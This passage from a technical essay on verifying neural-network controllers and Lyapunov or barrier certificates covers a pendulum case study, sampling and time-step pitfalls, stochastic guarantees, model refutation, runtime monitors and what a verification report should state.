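The initial training box has an area of 108 in the plane of angle and speed. An ellipse with an area of 0.16 and the same proportions as the box would extend only 7 degrees to either side of upright.

Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. In the gain experiment, replacing the matrix inequalities with alpha-beta-CROWN enlarges the certified area by a factor of 51 with the same controller and the same V. Training then adds another 52%. The matrix method is so conservative because it also uses quadratic constraints for the sine and the torque limit, although both are known exactly. An earlier analysis of a similar pendulum, *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024), lets sin θ take any value between 0 and θ for angles up to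 180 degrees. The constraint for the torque limit causes a similar loss. If commands can reach five times the motor's limit, this constraint allows the delivered torque to be anywhere from a fifth of the command to all of it. That range applies even to tiny commands, which the real motor would deliver in full.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak tried many narrower ranges of angle and command for the baseline. These constraints are tighter within those ranges, so the factor of 51 does not come from one poor choice of range. The Berkeley dissertation *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers* also describes checking known nonlinearities directly and using such constraints only for the uncertainty. It proposes another remedy as well, which is to use polynomial constraints for known nonlinearities in sum-of-squares programs.

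The uncertain torque leaves a smaller region to certify. At 75% of its maximum, the motor delivers 0.5625 Nm and cannot lift a pendulum at rest that leans more than 50 degrees from upright. In the gain experiment, a disturbance opposing the motor leaves 0.675 Nm, which is enough to lift the pendulum from up to 66 degrees.

The matrix method takes about two seconds, while the verifier takes between 9 and 99 minutes on a fast graphics card. For the jointly trained pairs, verification took almost four times as long with uncertain torque as in the gain experiment, even though the V for uncertain torque had hidden layers of 32 neurons instead of 128. A likely reason is that the gain experiment has more margin when d is nonzero, because the dissipation inequality is then easier to satisfy by 10,000 d^2, before scaling, whereas no value of s relaxes the decrease condition.

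The verifier certified nearly the largest region that could be proved with the trained V. In the gain experiment with joint training, the certified area was 12.5, and the gradient search found no violation up to an area of 13.1. Before training, the two areas were practically the same.

These areas are projections from four dimensions to two. A pair of angle and speed counts as certified if some value of the controller's memory puts the full state in the sublevel set. If the memory always starts at zero, the usable area may be smaller. For example, let V = x^2 + (z - x)^2, with x the physical state and z the memory. At level 1, the projection is |x| ≤ 1, but if z starts at 0, the full state is in the set only when |x| ≤ 0.707. To use the whole projected area, the engineer has to set the memory from the first measurement, which is possible here because the controller measures both angle and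 speed.

### The time step

The proof applies to the Euler map, which only approximates a real pendulum's continuous motion between updates. The controller doesn't have this problem, because a computer can run exactly the update that the verifier checked.

To bound the error roughly, suppose the motor torque and the disturbance stay constant during each step and the speed is at most 5 rad/s. Adding the largest possible friction, gravity, motor torque and disturbance gives an acceleration of at most about 55 rad/s^2. In one step, Euler's method can then be wrong by up to 0.0027 rad in the angle and 0.012 rad/s in the speed. The largest disturbance changes the speed by 0.02 rad/s per step, so the neglected speed error can be more than half as large as the effect the check was designed to cover. The check also neglects the error in the angle, which the disturbance d does not directly affect.

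In most states the error is much smaller. Without d, it shrinks to zero as the state approaches the upright equilibrium, so it may well be harmless. To prove this, the engineer can bound the error as a function of the state and treat it as another disturbance added to the next state. The certified area would probably shrink somewhat.

### The excluded neighbourhood of the origin

The check excludes a small ball around the point where the state, operator output and disturbance are all zero, because the dissipation inequality holds only with equality there. The invariance condition does not need this exclusion, because V at the next state is far below ρ near that point.

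With uncertain torque, V falls by at least a fixed amount per step outside the ball, so every trajectory reaches the ball after finitely many steps. For the initial controller, the matrix-inequality certificate can complete the proof because it doesn't have to exclude a neighborhood of the origin. If its region contains the ball, every trajectory that enters the ball converges to the upright position. Joint training changes the controller, so the trained controller needs a new local certificate, which takes only seconds to attempt.

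This repair does not carry over directly to the gain. A disturbance can repeatedly push the state out of the ball, and each step inside the ball may violate the dissipation inequality slightly. Over unlimited time these violations can add up without limit, so the gain of 100 remains unproved for trajectories that keep returning to the ball.

### Bounding boxes found by sampling

For each candidate level ρ, the program replaces the large training box with a smaller one, which gives the verifier tighter bounds. To build the smaller box, it samples states, keeps those with V ≤ ρ, takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, and adds a small margin. If part of the sublevel set lies outside this box, the verifier never checks that part.

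The running system shows how this could lead to a false result. With p = 0.8, |d| ≤ 0.05 and V = |x|, the candidate set for its one-step map might be |x| ≤ 0.87 while the sampled box extends only to |x| = 0.86. Every state in the box maps to a state with |x| ≤ 0.87, so the invariance check passes. But x = 0.87 with d = 0.05 maps to 0.871, so the set is not invariant.

How much of the set sampling misses depends on the set's shape. For a four-dimensional ellipsoid, the outermost of 10,000 uniform samples inside it typically falls about 2% short of the true half-width in each direction. With a million samples the shortfall is about 0.4%, so a margin of a few percent would be enough. But the sublevel set of a neural V could have a thin bulge or a separate piece that no sample hits, and no fixed percentage margin is guaranteed to cover it.

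Li and colleagues require the next state to be in the box, which makes the proof independent of the sampling. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition to certify the part of the sublevel set inside the box. In the example above, this correctly proves that |x| ≤ 0.86 is invariant. With this condition, a box that is too small only reduces the certified area.

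The next-state condition can even enlarge the certified set if the sublevel set would otherwise have to fit inside the box. In an example by Yang and colleagues, each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, the box is the square with both coordinates between -1 and 1, and V is the squared distance from the origin. The largest sublevel set inside the square is a disc of area 3.14, but the next-state condition certifies the whole square, which has area 4.

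For the pendulum, the condition adds eight linear inequalities, which set an upper and a lower limit on each of the four state variables. The verifier already computes the next state, so the inequalities should add little computation. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak have published their code, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could add these inequalities and rerun the check at the reported levels.

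## What a passed check guarantees, and how to test its assumptions

A passed check proves an implication. In the running example, it proves that if x' = -p x + x^3 + d holds at every instant, with p between 0.8 and 1.2 and |d| at most 0.05, then every trajectory that starts in |x| ≤ 0.85 stays there and eventually enters |x| ≤ 0.07. The check does not establish whether a real machine satisfies those conditions on the dynamics, p and d.

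Suppose the true value of p is 0.7. At x = 0.85, even without disturbance, x' = -0.595 + 0.614 = +0.019, so the state moves away from the target. It reaches the unsafe set |x| ≥ 0.9 after 1.05 time units and grows without bound before time 2.5. The solver's answer was still correct, because the implication does not cover p = 0.7, which is outside the uncertainty set. The property can still hold for some states outside that set. With p = 0.7 and no disturbance, a state that starts at 0.5 converges to zero.

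The implication holds from any starting time. If p dips to 0.7 for a while, then returns to its range and stays there, the proof applies again from the time p returns, provided the state is still within 0.85.

### Assumptions that never reach the solver

The formula contains only x, p and d, so it doesn't represent the controller separately. We can split the running example into the system x' = (2 - p)x + x^3 + u + d and the controller u = -2x. The formula assumes that the controller measures x exactly and that its command takes effect continuously and without delay.

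| Assumption | Possible reality | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| p stays in its range | p = 0.7 | a start at 0.85 becomes unsafe |
| The command acts at once | it arrives late by τ | target unstable if τ > 0.605 |
| The motor follows the command | it lags with time constant T | target unstable if T > 1 |
| The controller acts continuously | it updates every h | target unstable if h > 1.10 |
| The measurement is exact | it is wrong by up to e | disturbance bound grows by 2e |

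The thresholds for τ, T and h come from the linearised dynamics with p = 1 and d = 0. They mark where even local stability fails, and the guarantee over the certified region can fail well before the parameters reach them.

Sometimes no bounded interval contains every value a parameter can take. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) gives the example of a draining tank. Its outflow depends on the square root of the liquid height H, and linearising the equation gives a coefficient proportional to 1/√H. If the coefficient is 0.5 at height 1, it is 5 at height 0.01, and it grows without limit as the tank empties. A solver that accepts square roots, such as dReal, can check the original equation instead.

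A delay is harder to include because the motion depends on past states as well as the present one. We can treat a short delay τ as a disturbance of size 2|x(t) - x(t - τ)|. Inside |x| ≤ 0.85 the state never moves faster than 3.4, so this disturbance is at most 6.8τ. At the edge of the set, the worst-case inward push exceeds the disturbance bound by 0.016, which is enough to offset delays up to 0.0023. This limit is very conservative because the state never moves as fast as 3.4 near the edge.

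An unmodelled state can break the guarantee even when the lag is far below the stability threshold. Suppose the motor has a time constant of 0.1 and starts with no torque at x = 0.85. At first nothing opposes the outward motion, and x passes 0.9 within 0.05 time units. The certificate covers only x, but the starting condition now also includes the motor's torque, so repairing the proof requires a certificate that depends on both.

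The pendulum study did not address the difference between its Euler map and the continuous motion. Even with an exact map, the state can leave the certified set and return between two updates. If its speed is at most v and updates are a time h apart, it can move at most vh/2 outside the set, so enlarging the unsafe set by that distance in the check accounts for motion between updates.

Sensor error disturbs the controller and also affects the starting condition. The shell check tolerates a total disturbance of 0.0557 and, with |d| ≤ 0.05, has room for a sensor error of only 0.0028. At the start, an error of 0.025 means that a state measured at 0.85 may actually be at 0.875, where p = 0.8 and d = 0.05 push it outwards.

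A learned model's error bound can depend on conditions that the state x does not include, such as temperature and battery charge. If all the data came from a warm room and a full battery, the bound covers only those conditions, regardless of which values of x the data included. Wear can also change the system after the data are collected. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to reclaim guarantees from a probabilistic certificate after the system has changed.

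### Noise without a bound

Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any fixed bound. If the disturbance in the one-step map is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0125, the bound of 0.05 is four standard deviations. The chance of exceeding it is only 0.006% in one step, but 47% over 10,000 steps. One large disturbance does no harm when the state is near the target, but given unlimited time, a long enough run of outward disturbances will drive the state out of any bounded set with probability one. The guarantee therefore has to be a probability, and often it needs a time limit too.

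Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, model noise as Brownian motion, which pushes the state in a new random direction at every instant. The rate of change of V is then itself random, so they use its expected value, written LV. For dx = f(x)dt + σ(x)dB with a single state variable, it is

LV = V'(x) f(x) + (1/2) σ(x)^2 V''(x),

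where V' and V'' are derivatives with respect to x. The second term appears because noise moves the state both ways, and on a curve that bends upwards the rises outweigh the falls.

If LV ≤ 0 wherever V < c2, a state that starts at x0 stays in that set forever with probability at least 1 - V(x0)/c2. This is because the expected value of V never rises above V(x0) and V equals c2 when the state leaves, so if the state leaves with probability q, q · c2 can be at most V(x0). For the nominal system with noise 0.5x dB and V = x^2, LV = x^2(2x^2 - 1.75), so LV ≤ 0 up to |x| = 0.935. The lower bound on the probability of staying inside is about 71% for a start at 0.5 and 98.9% for a start at 0.1.

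Su and colleagues apply this to a Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables and noise proportional to each. They compute the quadratic function

V = 2.2439 x1^2 - 1.561 x1x2 + 1.4634 x2^2

and use dReal to verify it up to the level 2.3151. A start at (0.5, 0.5) has V = 0.537 and converges with probability at least 77%. At (1, 0), V is 2.24 and the guarantee falls to 3%, although the point lies inside the verified ellipse. A picture of the ellipse alone would therefore mislead.

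The neural function certifies a larger region but fails near the origin, so the quadratic function covers that inner region. The probability bound is the chance of reaching the inner region multiplied by the chance of converging from there. If those are at least 50% and 80%, the combined guarantee is 40%.

These results assume that the noise vanishes at the origin, which is not true of wind. With constant noise 0.05 dB and V = x^2, LV is positive near the origin but never exceeds 0.0025 on |x| ≤ 0.85. For a start at 0.1, the probability of leaving within time t is at most (0.01 + 0.0025t)/0.7225, which is 5% for t = 10 and 36% for t = 100. After 285 time units the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The bound is weak mostly because of the choice of V. The function e^(50x^2) rises far more steeply towards the edge, and it lowers the bound for t = 100 to about 3 in 10^15.

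The stochastic method in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* uses a barrier to compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Stronger claims deserve suspicion. For example, a 2021 paper claimed that a certain type of barrier function keeps a noisy system safe with probability one, but So, Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the theorem with a toy example in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. They also derive a modified condition that does give probability one, and they discuss the role of unbounded control inputs, which real motors can't supply, in guarantees this strong.

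### Refuting the set with data

A single observation that no allowed p and d could produce refutes an uncertainty set, but measurements cannot prove the set correct, since the next gust may be stronger than any so far. If a thousand independent readings all fall within the bound, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of readings would violate it. Readings taken seconds apart in the same wind are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence.

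For this reason Prajna (2003), in *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation*, calls "model validation" a misnomer; his method proves that a model is wrong. Suppose measurements place the state in a set X0 at time 0 and in a set XT at time T. Prajna looks for a function B(x, p, t) that never increases along any trajectory of the model, for any allowed parameters p, yet is higher everywhere on XT at time T than anywhere on X0 at time 0. If such a B exists, no trajectory of the model can start in X0 at time 0 and be in XT at time T.

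His first example is x' = -p x^3 with a constant p between 0.5 and 2. The state measures between 0.85 and 0.95 at the start and between 0.55 and 0.65 at time 4. Prajna finds a polynomial B with nine terms. For positive x, a simpler function also works:

B = t - 1/x^2.

B changes at the rate 1 - 2p, which is never positive when p ≥ 0.5, so B cannot increase under the model. But B is at most -1.11 at the start and, based on the measurement, at least 0.69 at time 4, so the model is wrong. Since 1/x^2 grows by exactly 2pt, a constant p would fit the same measurements only if it were between 0.12 and 0.27.

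With more than two measurements, testing them in pairs can miss a contradiction. Prajna's second example allows p between 1 and 4 and adds a third measurement:

| Time | Measured x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The first interval requires p ≤ 1.10 and the second requires p ≥ 3.90. Each pair of measurements is consistent with some allowed p, but no single p fits all three. Prajna detects this without simulation by writing both intervals as one larger system with a shared p, in which the first segment must end where the second begins. The refutation applies only to a constant p. If p may vary with time, a value of 1.09 during the first interval and 4 during the second fits all three measurements. Letting p vary allows more trajectories, which makes the model harder to refute and also harder to certify.

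The method can also reject the form of a model. Prajna generated data from a gene circuit in which one gene activates another along a smooth curve, then proved that a model with an abrupt on-off switch could not reproduce the data with any parameters in the assumed ranges. *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) returns to the x^3 example and calls the yes-or-no test conservative. It instead compares the predicted probability distribution of the state with the measured one, and uses the distance between them as a degree of validation.

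### A residual test

Engineers can run a simpler test on every velocity they measure. They subtract the nominal velocity, -x + x^3, from the measured one to get the residual. If p and d are in their ranges, the size of the residual is at most 0.2|x| + 0.05 plus the measurement error, which was estimated earlier at 0.015 for velocities computed from positions.

Suppose the real system has p = 0.7 and no disturbance, and the readings happen to be exact:

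| x | Measured velocity | Nominal velocity | Residual | Limit with error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | -0.183 | -0.273 | 0.090 | 0.125 | consistent |
| 0.6 | -0.204 | -0.384 | 0.180 | 0.185 | consistent |
| 0.8 | -0.048 | -0.288 | 0.240 | 0.225 | set refuted |

Only readings beyond |x| = 0.65 can show that p is wrong. Below that, readings produced by a weak p could also come from an allowed p with some disturbance. A machine that works well spends nearly all its time close to the target, so months of routine data may contain no evidence about p, the parameter that matters at the edge. The test therefore has to include supervised runs that start far from the target.

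The readings at 0.3 are uninformative but harmless, because the proof requires only that the velocities be ones the model allows, whatever the "true" p is. If there were no measurement error, the limit on the residual would be exactly this requirement.

### Monitoring during operation

A monitor repeats such tests while the machine runs. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note that every model deviates from the real world, and that the verified properties are guaranteed only if the real system fits the model. Their method derives the monitor from the verified model and proves the monitor correct. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the monitor checks both the controller's decisions and whether the physical system complies with the model.

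For the one-step map of the running system, the monitor checks whether some allowed p and d lead from the last state to the present one. From x = 0.8, the next state must lie between 0.7502 and 0.7922. With p = 0.7 it is 0.7952, which triggers an alarm while the state is still well below 0.85. This exceeds the limit by only 0.003, so if each position reading could be off by 0.002, a monitor that allowed for that error would miss the violation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

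An alarm helps only if the machine has a fallback, such as a brake or a simpler controller, that still works under the conditions that set off the alarm.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes another kind of monitor, which checks the certificate itself, but only at states the machine may reach next. With 100 grid points per axis, a region with six state variables has a trillion points, while a single path needs about a hundred. If observations arrive every 0.1 time units and stopping takes 0.3, the monitor must cover the next 0.5 time units and finish each check within 0.1. In the running example, the speed never exceeds 0.56 inside |x| ≤ 0.85, so from x = 0.5 the monitor would check the interval from 0.22 to 0.78. The proof holds only if this interval contains the future motion. The speed bound comes from the same model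 of the dynamics, so if the model is wrong, the monitor may check the wrong states.

For noisy systems, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the condition that the expected value of B never rises. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets, before each step, that B will go up. If the certificate is valid, these bets make no money on average, so the chance of reaching 20 coins and setting off a false alarm at any point in a run is at most 5%. The same argument bounded the chance of leaving a sublevel set.

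One of their experiments shows that a certificate's assumptions can fail without the system becoming unsafe. They added noise partway through each run, which invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe. They also tested a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Under injected faults such as rotated commands, 83 of 180 runs left the permitted workspace, and that number fell to 19 when alarms stopped the arm.

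Those 19 point to a limit of the method. The rules cap each bet so that the gambler cannot go bankrupt. If B rises without interruption from B0 to 1, its level in the unsafe set, the gambler ends with at most 1/B0 coins. With B0 = 0.1, that is at most 10 coins, too few to trigger an alarm set at 20. This is reasonable, because a certificate with B0 = 0.1 allows a 10% chance of failure, so one failure does not contradict it at the 5% level. But it means the monitor can miss a fast, direct exit. In some faulty runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Cao and colleagues also warn that a low alarm rate does not prove the certificate valid, and that a monitor can miss a crossing between two samples.

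### Large sets or small ones

Scaling the ranges of the running example by a common factor shows how much a larger uncertainty set costs:

| Factor | p | \|d\| up to | Certified starts | State settles within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.025 | \|x\| < 0.934 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.05 | \|x\| < 0.861 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.10 | \|x\| < 0.671 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.15 | none | – |

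The argument for large sets is that a proof is worthless if the set leaves out the real system, and the p = 0.7 example supports this. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) objects that large sets include many combinations of values that never occur, and instead measures the proportion of systems in a set that meet the requirement.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that worst-case design can be the more dangerous choice. They prove that, for a broad class of linear systems, every controller that works on a bounded set fails for some parameter value outside it. Anyone who chooses a bounded set therefore accepts a risk of failure outside it, usually without estimating that risk. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) likewise calls this risk "usually overlooked".

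Their example is the system y' = p y + q u, whose two uncertain parameters are Gaussian, p with mean -10 and standard deviation 10, and q with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The uncertainty set lets each parameter deviate from its mean by up to 17, which covers 91% of cases. Controller A is stable throughout this set, so a worst-case check accepts it. The check rejects controller B, which is unstable in a small corner of the set where p is close to 7 and q is close to 3. However, A is unstable whenever p exceeds 10, which happens in 2.3% of cases. B is unstable only when p exceeds 2q, which happens in 0.02% of cases, so A is 112 times as likely to be unstable.

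The example is sound, but it depends largely on a badly shaped set. A deviation of 17 is 1.7 standard deviations for p but 3.4 for q. If the box extends the same number of standard deviations for both p and q, A passes up to 2.0 and B up to 2.5, so B also does better in the worst-case check. The probabilistic calculation has a weakness too, because the factor of 112 depends on the tails of two assumed Gaussian distributions, and engineers rarely know those tails better than they know a range.

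A compromise is to use data to decide which parameters the check should cover. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) samples parameters from their posterior distribution given the measurements, constructs a barrier from some of the samples and tests it on the others, which yields a probabilistic guarantee.

When a solver can check a certificate quickly, the engineer can run the check for several nested sets instead of just one and report all the results, as in the table above. The smallest set describes normal operation, and a larger one shows which guarantees still hold if a bound turns out to be too tight. If p might fall to 0.7, the row for factor 2 still certifies initial states up to 0.671, which is more useful in practice than a stronger claim that may not apply.

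### What to report

A report of a passed check should let a reader reconstruct the implication and judge its "if" part. It should state:

- **The property**, with the starting set and any time limit. For the running system: from |x| ≤ 0.85 the state stays there, and it reaches |x| ≤ 0.07 within 134 time units.
- **The equations**, including the controller, and whether they describe continuous motion or a one-step map with a given time step.
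- **The uncertainty set**, with units, norms and any relations between the unknowns, and whether each quantity is constant, drifts at a limited rate or may jump.
- **The origin of each bound**: a specification, a theorem or data. For data, the report should give the number of samples, the region and conditions they cover, and the measurement error.
- **Attempts to refute the set**, including how far from the target the test data reach.
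- **The exact condition**, the region checked, any excluded neighbourhood of the target and the argument that covers it.
- **The solver**, its version, tolerance and answer, together with a point that satisfies all the assumptions and a false claim that the solver rejected.
- **The margin**, for example the factor by which the whole set could grow before the check fails (1.07 for the shell from 0.07 to 0.85).
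- **The effects left out**, such as delay, motor lag, sampling and sensor error, with an estimate of the size of each.
- **For random noise**, the probability as a function of the starting state, and what is random: the noise during operation, the data behind the model, or both.
- **The monitor and the fallback**, if there are any, and how long the machine needs to reach a safe state after an alarm.
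- **The files** needed to repeat the check: the weights of the networks and the formula as the solver received it.
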